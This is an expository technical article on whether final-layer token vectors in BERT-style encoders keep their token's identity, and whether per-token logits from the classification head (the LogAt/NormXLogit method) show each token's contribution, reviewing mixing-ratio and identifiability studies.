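# Token identity in the final layer of BERT-style encoders, and whether token logits show each token's contribution

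## The encoder, its output head and the claim about token logits

BERT is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented it in *BERT* as a general base for language tasks, and many later models based on it, such as RoBERTa, have nearly the same design. These models are all encoders, which take in a whole text at once and return one vector for each small unit of it. To use these vectors for a task, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative, a developer adds a small network called the output head and trains it together with the encoder. The head usually takes only the vector at [CLS], a special marker at the start of every text.

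In such a classifier, the head never receives the vectors at the actual words. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) proposed passing each of these vectors through the head separately and treating the resulting score as a measure of how much that word mattered to the prediction. They justify this by arguing that the vector at a word's position still carries the word's identity after the last layer. Whether the scores measure each word's contribution depends on what the final-layer vectors contain and what the head does with them.

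### From a review to final-layer vectors

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of rarer words, from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. It adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator token, [SEP], at the end; in tasks with two sentences, another [SEP] separates them. If every word stays whole, the review "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." takes up eleven positions: [CLS], seven words, a comma, a full stop and [SEP]. Another special token, [MASK], replaces hidden words during training.

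Each position starts with an input vector that is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. In BERT-base, the smaller of Devlin and colleagues' two main models, each vector has 768 entries. The input vector at [CLS] is the same for every text because its token, place and sentence marker never change, so anything specific to this review in the final [CLS] vector must have come from the other positions.

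The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer begins with an attention block. For a position i, every attention head in the block (BERT-base has 12 per layer, and they have nothing to do with the output head) computes a weight αᵢⱼ for each position j, including i itself. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The attention head multiplies each incoming vector xⱼ by learned matrices, an operation written f(xⱼ) below, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. A residual connection adds the original xᵢ to this sum, unchanged. Layer normalization then brings the total to a standard scale: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift to each entry. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis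 of Masked Language Models*, write the output of the block in essentially this form:

x̃ᵢ = LN( xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ) )

Here LN stands for layer normalization, h runs over the attention heads and j over the positions.

The second half of a layer is a feed-forward network. It expands the 768 entries of x̃ᵢ to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Another residual connection and another layer normalization complete the layer. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

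After the last layer there are still eleven vectors, one per position, called the final-layer vectors. The one at "movie" began as a vector for the word "movie" in the third position. Since then, twelve attention blocks may have added information from "mediocre" and "bad".

### The head that reads [CLS]

For classification, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final-layer vector at [CLS] by a matrix with one row per class, which gives one number per class. A common variant has two stages. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, describe it with an equation that amounts to

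y = u(cA + a)B + b

where c is the final-layer vector at [CLS], A and a are the weights and biases of a "pooler" layer, u is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and B and b belong to the classification layer proper. The entries of y are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σₘ exp(yₘ)

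If the review received logits of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", softmax would convert them to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

Developers build such a classifier by fine-tuning. They take an encoder already trained on large amounts of plain text, add a new head, and train both on labelled examples. During fine-tuning, the head receives only [CLS] vectors.

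### Logit attribution

Abbasi and colleagues give their procedure the name Logit Attribution, or LogAt. It begins with an ordinary prediction. The encoder processes the review once, the head turns the vector at [CLS] into logits, and the highest of these fixes the predicted class, say "negative". The same head, with the same weights, then goes to work on the final-layer vectors at "the", "movie", "is" and so on. Each of them yields a full set of logits, from which LogAt keeps the one for the predicted class:

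LogAt(i) = Head(zᵢ)[ĉ]

where zᵢ is the final-layer vector at position i and ĉ is the predicted class. This number is the token logit. Tokens with the highest values count as the most important, and the sign of the logit, on the reading of Abbasi and colleagues, shows whether a token speaks for or against the class. Anyone who wants to know which words favour "positive" can keep the other logit instead.

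The full NormXLogit method multiplies each LogAt score by the length of the token's input embedding, on the grounds that rarer and more informative words tend to have longer embeddings. The argument from token identity applies only to the LogAt score.

LogAt is attractive partly because it needs only one pass through the encoder and no gradients (derivatives of the output with respect to the input), which many rival methods rely on. With NormXLogit, Abbasi and colleagues could fit 750 inputs of 512 tokens into 48 gigabytes of GPU memory at once. They could fit only one with DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues' method for tracing each token's share through every layer.

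The procedure also applies to masked-word prediction if every vocabulary entry counts as a class. Suppose [MASK] replaces "mediocre" in the review, and the model correctly predicts "mediocre" from the final-layer vector at [MASK]. LogAt applies the same word-predicting head to the vectors at the other positions and keeps the logit for "mediocre" at each one. The score of "bad" is then the logit for "mediocre" at the position of "bad".

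BERT's word-predicting head is trained partly on vectors at ordinary words, while a classification head is not. In BERT's initial training, Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random and train the model to predict the original word at each of those positions. They replace the selected token with [MASK] 80% of the time, replace it with a random token 10% of the time, and leave it unchanged the remaining 10%. Even at ordinary words, though, the head is trained only to predict the word that belonged at that position.

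### The argument for the reading

Abbasi and colleagues call the token logits "a direct reflection of each token's contribution". They reach this in three steps:

1. Attention blocks mostly preserve their input.
2. The vectors in the last layer therefore retain the identity of the original tokens.
3. The logits computed from those vectors therefore reflect what each token contributed.

Kobayashi and colleagues provide the evidence for the premise about attention blocks. In the formula for the block's output, the preserving effect is the part at position i that comes from xᵢ itself, through the residual connection and the attention that the position pays to itself. The mixing effect is the part that comes from the other positions. By their measure, the mixing effect in BERT-base is on average only about 19% of the two combined.

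That figure describes one attention block at a time, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave the feed-forward networks out of their analysis. The claim about the last layer covers twelve attention blocks in a row, each followed by a feed-forward network. A small amount of mixing per block could stay small over the whole stack or build up, and measuring the effect in a single block doesn't show which happens.

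Whether token logits show each token's contribution is a separate question from token identity, because it depends on the head as well as on the vectors. Suppose the final-layer vector at "bad" contains only the word "bad". The head would still have to respond to that vector as it responds to the trace of "bad" in the [CLS] vector, and it was trained only on [CLS] vectors. It might, because the same weights process every position within each layer and residual connections tie each layer's output to its input, so vectors at different positions may well encode a negative judgement in similar ways. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

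Abbasi and colleagues' second rationale is that the input vector of [CLS] is the same for every text, so fine-tuning has to train the attention blocks to build the final [CLS] vector from the tokens that matter for the task. They infer that [CLS] comes to resemble those tokens most, and they use the head to identify them. If "mediocre" and "bad" supplied most of the final [CLS] vector, the head should return similar logits for their vectors and for [CLS].

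This rationale is in some tension with the argument from preservation. It requires the [CLS] position to take in a lot from other positions, whereas the argument from preservation requires the word positions to take in little. Both can be true of the same encoder, since the 19% is an average and [CLS] has a special role. Resemblance is also ambiguous evidence, because the vector at "movie" might end up close to the [CLS] vector either because [CLS] drew on "movie" or because both positions drew on "bad".

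### What "identity" and "contribution" can mean

The statement that a vector keeps the identity of its token can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that the token can be recovered from the vector. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call a vector identifiable if some function maps it closer to its own token's input vector than to any other input vector from the same sentence. The stronger reading is that the token makes up most of the vector. Brunner and colleagues ask whether recovery is enough to equate a vector with its word, or whether one also has to know how much of the word is left in it. In their measurements on BERT, recovery often succeeded even where other tokens outweighed the original one.

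The review shows how this can happen. To recover "movie", a lookup only has to pick one candidate out of eleven, which takes about three and a half bits of information, and the vector has 768 entries in which to store them. The final-layer vector at "movie" could consist of one part "movie" and four parts negative judgement on the whole sentence, with the same judgement present at all other positions. The lookup could still succeed using the small part specific to "movie", because the shared part matches all candidates equally well. However, a head that detects negative judgements would return a high logit for "movie", although the word itself is not negative. The token's identity would be intact in the modest sense, but its logit would be high because of "mediocre" and "bad".

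"Contribution" can mean a term in an exact sum. In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues split the final-layer vector at [CLS] into one piece per input token and pass the pieces through the head, which gives terms that add up to the model's logit for a class. The total is exact, but how it is divided depends on conventions wherever the network is nonlinear. Suppose a unit in a feed-forward network receives 3 from "mediocre" and −1 from "movie". Its input is 2, and its output, with the activation function usual in BERT, is about 1.95. DecompX scales both shares by the same factor, 1.95/2, which gives roughly 2.93 and −0.98, but other rules would also preserve the total. Token logits come from vectors other than the one at [CLS] and need not add up to any particular value. If a head returned 2 at all eleven positions, they would sum to 22, while the model's logit would still be 2.

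Contribution can also mean the change in the output when the token is removed. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) groups a substantial portion of the literature on explaining models under this idea, and distinguishes methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarize the feature's influence. In a text, one can remove a token by deleting it or replacing it with [MASK], and the two methods may give different results.

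Abbasi and colleagues use the sentence about the mediocre movie to illustrate a weakness of methods that remove one token at a time: the review is still negative if only "mediocre" or only "bad" is removed. Suppose the logit for "negative" is 4, and an exact sum assigns 2 to each of the two words. If either word is masked, attention may shift towards the other, and the logit may fall only to 3.7. Each word then supplies half of the logit according to the sum, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar where words are redundant. A high token logit for "bad" would match the sum but not the small effect of removing the word.

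Abbasi and colleagues don't say which sense of "contribution" they mean. Their signed scores for each class suggest a term in a sum, but their deletion tests measure the effect of removing tokens. In those tests, on three BERT classification tasks, LogAt does better than a random ranking and worse than DecompX. The tests mask the top-ranked tokens together, so a ranking that puts "mediocre" and "bad" first can score well because masking both words has a large effect, even if masking either one alone has little.

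## How much an attention block preserves of its input

The premise that attention blocks mostly preserve their input comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, who wrote a block's output at each position as an exact sum with one term per input position. They compared the length of the position's own term with the length of the sum of the other terms. In BERT and RoBERTa, the position's own term is several times longer on average, so the premise holds for a single block. However, after the first layer, the vector that a block preserves already contains information from more than one token.

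### One term per position

Take the position of "movie" in the review about the mediocre film. The attention heads bring something to it from all eleven positions, including its own, and the output of attention is the total:

aᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ)

The term aᵢⱼ collects what all attention heads together bring from position j to position i.

The residual connection then adds xᵢ, the vector that stood at "movie" before the block. It comes from position i, so it joins that position's own term:

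yᵢ = (xᵢ + aᵢᵢ) + Σ(j≠i) aᵢⱼ

Layer normalization looks like an obstacle, because it divides by a standard deviation and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. Kobayashi and colleagues get round this by treating the standard deviation of the whole vector as a single number, which is known once the block has run. The mean causes no trouble, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If y is a sum of vectors yⱼ, then

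LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, where g(yⱼ) = γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y)

Here m is the mean of a vector's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector's entries, γ and β are the learned scaling and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of layer normalization.

Suppose vectors had only four entries, the position's own part were (4, 0, 2, −2), and the other positions contributed (−1, −1, 1, 1). The sum is (3, −1, 3, −1), which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Without the learned scaling and shift, normalization turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1). Subtracting each part's own mean and dividing by 2, the standard deviation of the sum, gives (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5) for the position's own part and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the contribution from other positions. These add up to the normalized output.

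The terms add up exactly to the block's output, but they don't show what the block would return if the other positions were missing. In the example, the position's own part has a standard deviation of about 2.24, so normalizing it alone would give roughly (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34). The decomposition also fixes the attention weights at their values in the full sentence. If "movie" attends strongly to "mediocre", less attention is left for "bad", and the decomposition doesn't record this indirect influence.

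### The mixing ratio

The next step is to sort the terms into two groups. The preserving part is g(xᵢ + aᵢᵢ), and the mixing part is the sum of g(aᵢⱼ) over all other positions. The shift β belongs to neither, so Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out. They measure each part by its norm, the length of the vector, and define the mixing ratio as

rᵢ = ‖mixing part‖ / (‖mixing part‖ + ‖preserving part‖)

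If the mixing part at "movie" has a norm of 1.5 and the preserving part a norm of 6.5, the ratio is 1.5/(1.5 + 6.5), or 18.75%. The preserving part is then more than four times as long as the mixing part.

The 18.75% compares the lengths of the two parts and is not the share of the output vector that comes from context. The lengths of two vectors add up to the length of their sum only if both point in the same direction. If the two parts in the example were at right angles, the output would have a length of about 6.7 and would point 13 degrees away from the preserving part. Whether that turn matters depends on what comes next. An output head that responded mainly to the direction of the mixing part would react strongly to that part, even though it is short.

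Contributions from context can also cancel, because the norm is taken of their sum. If "mediocre" and "bad" pulled the vector at "movie" in opposite directions, the mixing part could have a small norm even though each word contributed a lot. But little of either contribution would then remain in the output, so the norm of the sum is the sensible choice for measuring what the vector contains.

### What Kobayashi and colleagues measured

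Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 32 variants of BERT and RoBERTa, including 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in their training seed and BERT models with 2 to 24 layers. All were pre-trained but not fine-tuned. The main results come from 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens, with roughly 12% of the tokens replaced by [MASK]. They also checked the results on film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other (MNLI), and news sentences (CoNLL-2003).

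For every position in every layer, they calculated the ratio in five ways that differ in how much of the block they include. The averages on the Wikipedia passages were as follows.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, with an assumed residual share of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms of the attention terms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
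| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by attention weights alone, an attention block in BERT preserves very little of its input, since a position gives on average only about 3% of its attention to itself. The position's own share rises to about 15% when measured by the norms of the weighted vectors, because a small weight can multiply a long vector. Both figures ignore the residual connection. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema accounted for it by assuming that it contributes as much as attention, which puts the mixing ratio (the share that comes from other positions) at slightly under one half. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured the residual vector and found a ratio of 22.3%, or 18.8% with normalization included.

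The average stays low across datasets and seeds. On the three other datasets, the ratio for BERT-base was between 18.3% and 18.6%, although the texts were much shorter. The 25 copies with different seeds averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

Individual positions differ far more. In BERT-base, the ratio on Wikipedia ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so at some positions context contributed more than the block's input did. On the film reviews the maximum was 44.9%, so the preserving part was the longer one at every position. This is the best evidence for the premise on text like the review of the mediocre film, but the model had not yet been trained to classify reviews.

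### Why attention adds so little

If attention's output were about as long as the vector the residual connection adds, the mixing ratio would be close to 50%. At a ratio of 22.3%, the mixing part is less than a third as long as the preserving part. Attention must therefore produce much shorter vectors than it receives, and Kobayashi and colleagues propose two reasons why.

The first is that the learned transformations shrink vectors. To estimate the effect, they assume that all attention heads use the same weights, which lets them merge the functions fʰ into one function f. They then ask how much f changes the length of a random vector x with d entries:

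‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ √( (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / d )

The σ are the singular values of f, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along its principal directions. A result below 1 indicates shrinking, and the average over BERT-base's layers is 0.88.

That effect is too small to explain the measurements. If attention returned vectors 0.88 times as long as its input, drawn entirely from other positions, the ratio would still be 0.88/1.88, or about 47%. The second proposed reason must therefore explain more of the result: attention tends to put large weights on small vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that for frequent tokens, the weight αᵢⱼ and the length of the transformed vector are negatively correlated. An attention head that gives 80% of its weight to a full stop whose transformed vector has a length of 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4, while the same weight on a vector of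 length 5 would add one of length 4.

Geometry may also contribute. Attention computes weighted averages, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles, weighted equally, average to a vector of length 0.71.

The different model sizes allow a rough check of the explanation by shrinking.

| Model | Layers | Mean mixing ratio | Highest mixing ratio | Estimated change in length |
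|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 70.4% | 1.86 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 70.7% | 1.24 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 85.5% | 1.31 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 65.2% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 61.3% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 86.6% | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 73.4% | 1.30 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 87.9% | 0.94 |

Within the BERT family, the pattern fits well. The three smallest models expand vectors and mix the most, while BERT-large shrinks them the most and mixes the least. RoBERTa-base is an exception. Its transformations expand random vectors in every layer, by factors between 1.10 and 1.49, but it mixes less than any other model in the table except BERT-large. By the same arithmetic as before, an average factor of 1.30 would allow a ratio of about 57%, but the measured value before normalization is 19.6%. The effect of f on random vectors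 can't explain why the mixing part is short in this model. The cause could be the placement of the attention weights, or real vectors may lie in directions that f shrinks. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

Layer normalization lowers the ratio a little further in most of the models. In BERT-large the ratio falls from 19.1% to 14.9%, but in RoBERTa-large it barely changes. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the effect to the learned scaling γ, which seems to shrink the entries in which the attention output is large. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be the cause, since it scales both parts equally.

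Much of this last reduction may not survive to the end of the layer, where a second normalization follows the feed-forward network. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found strong negative correlations between the unusually large or small weights of BERT's two normalizations, so where one has an extreme weight, the other tends to have the opposite. They also calculated how much each input token contributes to the final [CLS] vector of a sentiment classifier and compared the ranking with one based on gradients. With the residual connection but neither normalization, the rank correlation was 0.73. Including the first normalization reduced it to −0.21, and including both raised it to 0.77. Gradients are not a perfect standard, but a drop of that size suggests that measurements taken between the two normalizations can mislead. The 18.8% figure was measured at that point, but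 the 22.3% measured before the first normalization is only slightly higher, so the main conclusion is the same with either figure.

### Layers, special tokens and frequent words

Attention blocks mix less in later layers, which matter most to an argument about final-layer vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average mixing ratio. This measure is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.67 for BERT-base and −0.98 for RoBERTa-base, where mixing declines at almost every step from one layer to the next.

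In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, the mixing ratio is higher at [MASK] positions (19% to 30%) than for all tokens together (15% to 20%). This makes sense because the model has to use the vector at [MASK] to predict a word it can only infer from context. The other models and datasets also showed relatively high ratios for [MASK] in these layers. On average, the block still preserves more than it mixes in, even though the [MASK] token itself contains no information about the missing word. What the block preserves there must be largely information that earlier layers brought in.

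The layer that mixes most into [CLS] varies by model. In several of the smaller BERT models, it is the last or second-to-last layer (BERT-tiny has only two layers). In BERT-large and both RoBERTa models, it is the first. Kobayashi and colleagues connect late mixing with one of BERT's training tasks, in which the model predicts from the [CLS] vector whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's training omitted this task. They can't explain why BERT-large, which was trained on it, still peaks in the first layer, although its later layers also mix a relatively large amount into [CLS].

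We would expect late mixing into [CLS] if it collects information from words whose vectors are nearly final. Abbasi and colleagues assume this when they argue that [CLS] comes to resemble the important tokens. But the models here used [CLS] to predict whether two passages belong together. A sentiment classifier might collect different information, and in different layers.

The mixing ratio also varies with word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most frequent (rank 1) to the rarest and correlated rank with the mixing ratio. The correlation was −0.54 in BERT-base and −0.71 in BERT-large, so the vectors of frequent words take in more context in these models. The 25 copies of BERT-base averaged −0.36, which suggests the tendency is real but less stable. In the smaller models, it disappeared (−0.02 for BERT-medium) or reversed (0.42 for BERT-mini).

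In a BERT-base classifier, the vectors at "the" and "is" probably contain more of the rest of the review than the vector at "mediocre" does. This partly supports using token logits, because rare words often express the review's verdict and their vectors change least. But a high token logit at "the" would be especially weak evidence that "the" itself contributed anything.

### From the block's input to the original token

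In all these results, "input" means the vector that enters the block, which is the token's input vector in the first layer but the output of eleven earlier layers in the twelfth. If the vector at "movie" consists mostly of a judgement on the whole review by then, a block that preserves its input also preserves that judgement. Less mixing in the late layers therefore keeps the vector close to what the middle layers produced, which may be far from the original input vector for "movie".

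*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, a model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones, the part of a token's vector added by the layers grows from a norm of 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, while the token's own embedding stays at about 3.1. Elsewhere in their argument, Abbasi and colleagues rely on the same kind of accumulation to justify multiplying by the length of the embedding. They describe each token's final vector as a mixture of the vectors of all tokens in the input.

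A long preserving part may also contain little that is specific to its token, even in an early layer. Kobayashi and colleagues draw on a finding by Ethayarajh (2019) that vectors from the same sentence tend to be similar in BERT. A component that all positions share counts towards the length of the preserving part, but it doesn't help distinguish "movie" from "mediocre". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preserving part of length 6.5 consists of a shared component of length 6 and, at right angles to it, a component of length 2.5 that is specific to "movie". If the mixing part, of length 1.5, contained none of the shared component, the fair comparison for token identity would be 1.5 with 2.5, which gives a ratio of 37.5% instead of 18.75%. The mixing part would probably contain some of the shared component too, but we still couldn't tell from a ratio of lengths how much of a token's identity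 remains.

The ratio leaves out the feed-forward network, which can also amplify or suppress context that attention has brought in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed this for BERT.

*GlobEnc* offers some indirect support for low mixing ratios in fine-tuned classifiers, because a more realistic account of the residual connection helped to explain these models. Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and again used gradient-based rankings for comparison. They first assumed, as Abnar and Zuidema had, that each block mixes and preserves equally, and then used mixing ratios calculated from the fine-tuned model instead. For a method based on attention weights, this change raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.19 on film reviews and from 0.13 to 0.53 on a hate-speech dataset.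 For a method based on norms, replacing the fixed one half with a measured residual vector raised the correlation on film reviews from 0.48 to 0.73.

The measurements date from 2021 and concern encoders designed in 2018 and 2019. In those models, normalization comes after the residual connection has added the block's input, an arrangement known as post-norm. Many newer models use pre-norm, for which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the formula

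y = x + Sublayer(LN(x))

where the sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward network. ModernBERT, an encoder released in late 2024, is built this way. The sum can be split by position here too, and the 2023 study of feed-forward blocks did so for two pre-norm models, GPT-2 and OPT. But the numbers need not carry over. In a pre-norm block, no learned scaling acts on the total after the addition, so normalization can't favour the residual vector over the attention output as it does in BERT-base. The residual vector can also grow from layer to layer, which would make each new addition relatively smaller. There appear to be no published mixing ratios for ModernBERT. Abbasi and colleagues also apply token logits to Llama 2, a pre-norm model that predicts the next word, and for that model the 2021 measurements provide no direct support.

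## Recovering input tokens from final-layer vectors

Brunner and colleagues tested whether tokens can be recovered from their vectors, which is the weaker sense of token identity. They recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer of BERT-base. This supports the second step in the argument for token logits, at least for a model without fine-tuning. However, they had to identify each token from among only a few dozen candidates, and a token can be recovered even if it makes up little of its vector.

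### The lookup experiment

Brunner and colleagues used the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), a collection of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The development set has 408 pairs and 21,723 tokens, with 26 to 92 tokens per pair. They ran every pair through the pre-trained BERT-base and kept the vectors from all twelve layers.

For each layer, they trained a map g that takes the vector at a position and tries to reproduce the input vector at the same position. The guess is the candidate closest to the result:

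guess(i) = argmaxⱼ cos( g(zᵢ), xⱼ )

Here zᵢ is the vector at position i in the layer under test, the xⱼ are the input vectors of the same text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The guess is right if j = i. In the review of the mediocre film, the map would estimate an input vector from the final-layer vector at "movie". The lookup would then choose the one of the eleven input vectors closest in direction to that estimate.

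They compared three versions of g. The first leaves zᵢ unchanged, so the lookup compares it with the candidates directly. The second is linear, with a 768 by 768 weight matrix, and the third is a neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also tried straight-line distance (L2) in place of the cosine. For each of ten random splits, they trained on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 15%. They kept all tokens of a sentence in the same part, so no test sentence was used in training.

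Without a trained map, the lookup works well up to about layer 4, then gets steadily worse. With the linear map and cosine distance, the identifiability rate is still 93% in the last layer, or about four errors in a text of 58 tokens. With cosine distance, the neural network does almost exactly as well as the linear map. Most of the identity information therefore survives in a changed form, and a linear map is enough to recover it.

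Cosine distance worked better than L2, which also depends on the lengths of vectors. Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT stores most of a token's identity in the direction of its vector. With L2, the maps also overfitted the training sentences. More training data would probably not have helped much. At layer 11, the neural network identified 80% of the test tokens after training on four fifths of the data and 82% after training on all of it.

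These results fit the low mixing ratios of single attention blocks. When Brunner and colleagues matched each layer's output to the previous layer's output, even the untrained lookup did well. Each layer changes the vectors only a little, but after twelve layers the changes are too large for a direct comparison with the input to work.

### Maps trained on one layer and tested on another

A map trained on layer 1 does much worse on later layers, and its token recovery rate falls below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovers 94% of tokens on that layer and does even better on almost every earlier layer.

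The likely reason is that the layer-12 map can use only information that survives to the final layer, and the early layers already contain that information in much the same form. The layer-1 map can also use features that later layers overwrite or move. This is better evidence for preservation than the 93% alone, because it suggests that part of each token's identity passes through the whole stack and can be recovered without a new map at every layer.

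The last layer is a partial exception. A map trained on layer 11 performs suddenly worse on layer 12, and Brunner and colleagues attribute this drop to the pre-training task that uses only the [CLS] vector.

### Few candidates, and help from position

With 58 candidates on average, random guessing would succeed about 1.7% of the time, so a rate of 93% is far above chance. (Dividing the 21,723 tokens by 408 gives an average of 53, which still puts the chance rate below 2%.) But the lookup only has to distinguish "movie" from "film" when both words occur in the text.

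Each candidate input vector includes the token's position and sentence marker as well as its word, so a map that recovered only the position could match some tokens without any information about the words. Brunner and colleagues note that tokens remain largely identifiable in all layers, even though BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, according to Lin and colleagues (2019). They conclude that tokens don't stay identifiable in BERT through position alone.

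That conclusion is reasonable, but position or the sentence marker must help a lot. In one of their MRPC examples, about a company's pie business, 14 of the 18 tokens in the second sentence also occur in the first. If the final-layer vectors contained only the words, the lookup would have to guess between the copies and get about half of them wrong. Paraphrases often overlap like this, so a rate of 93% is hardly possible unless the vectors also distinguish the copies. The experiment therefore measures how well the vectors identify word, position and sentence together, whereas the argument for token logits requires them to identify the word.

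The results were similar on two other datasets. One of them, CoLA, consists of single sentences averaging 11 tokens. Words repeat less often in these short sentences, but a random guess would be correct 9% of the time.

Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover the input vector of a neighbour up to three positions to the left or right. This worked much less well than recovering the token itself, and it got worse with distance and depth. It still worked to some extent, so the vector at "movie" probably reveals something about "the" and "is". Some of this information may not come from attention, because a vector that encodes its token's position also reveals its neighbours' positions, and some words make their neighbours easy to guess.

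### Harder tests on encoders

Figures are lower when the word must be identified without a list of candidates from the same text. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers to identify a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, from its vector at different depths. They tested 25 models, three of them encoders. For English, they used nouns, verbs and adjectives from a corpus of annotated sentences. One classifier was linear and the other was a small neural network with 64 hidden units.

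| Encoder | Linear, start | Linear, middle | Linear, end | Network, start | Network, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8% | 66.5% | 50.7% | 90.6% | 62.9% |
| BERT-large | 89.6% | 73.7% | 53.1% | 92.0% | 67.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4% | 67.3% | 30.9% | 92.0% | 31.8% |

In the final layer of BERT-base, the linear classifier identifies the correct lexeme only about half the time. A linear classifier can still identify grammatical features such as plural or past tense with 95% accuracy. The vectors seem to lose part of the word's identity but little of its grammatical information.

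The gap between 51% and 93% has several causes, some unrelated to the vectors. A classifier can only identify lexemes that appear often enough in its training data, and Li and Subramani found that rare lexemes account for most of the errors. The map in the lookup experiment avoids this problem because it estimates an input vector, which can be close to that of a word absent from its training data. The classifier's score is therefore a lower limit on what the vector contains. However, the lexemes are the same at every depth, so a shortage of examples alone can't explain why accuracy falls from 86% to 51% within one model.

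Li and Subramani also gave every word form a random label and trained classifiers to predict it. At the end of BERT-base, the linear classifier did only 10 percentage points worse on these arbitrary labels than on real lexemes. They infer that much of its success comes from memorizing surface forms rather than from using what "walk" and "walked" have in common. This is less of a problem for token identity, because a classifier can only predict an arbitrary label for "walked" if it can identify "walked". The control task is therefore itself a test of word identity, and accuracy on it falls with depth, from about 76% to 41%.

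Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) ran a still harder test in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, using a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They compared each vector with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, without training a map. In one negative review, "ashamed" remained the nearest entry to its own vector up to layer 9. It was second to [SEP] in layer 10 and outside the top five in layers 11 and 12. In the last layer, the nearest entry at many positions was "scenery", a word that doesn't occur in the review.

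Conti and colleagues conclude that the deeper vectors can no longer be interpreted in terms of the embeddings. That holds for direct comparison, but a trained map might still have recovered "ashamed" from the last layer. They show only one review in this detail, and the model had been fine-tuned, which may have changed its last layers. Still, many different tokens ended up near the same entry, "scenery", as they would if a component common to many positions had come to outweigh what was specific to each token.

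### The proof that different inputs give different vectors

A theorem from 2025 appears to settle the question of recovery much more generally. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is almost always true of decoder-only language models, in which each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. If s and s′ are two different texts and r is the final vector at the last token, then

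s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability one, where θ stands for the model's weights after training. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ) as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because all the model's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. They then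 show that gradient descent cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on a set of measure zero. Someone could still create a collision deliberately by giving two vocabulary entries identical embeddings.

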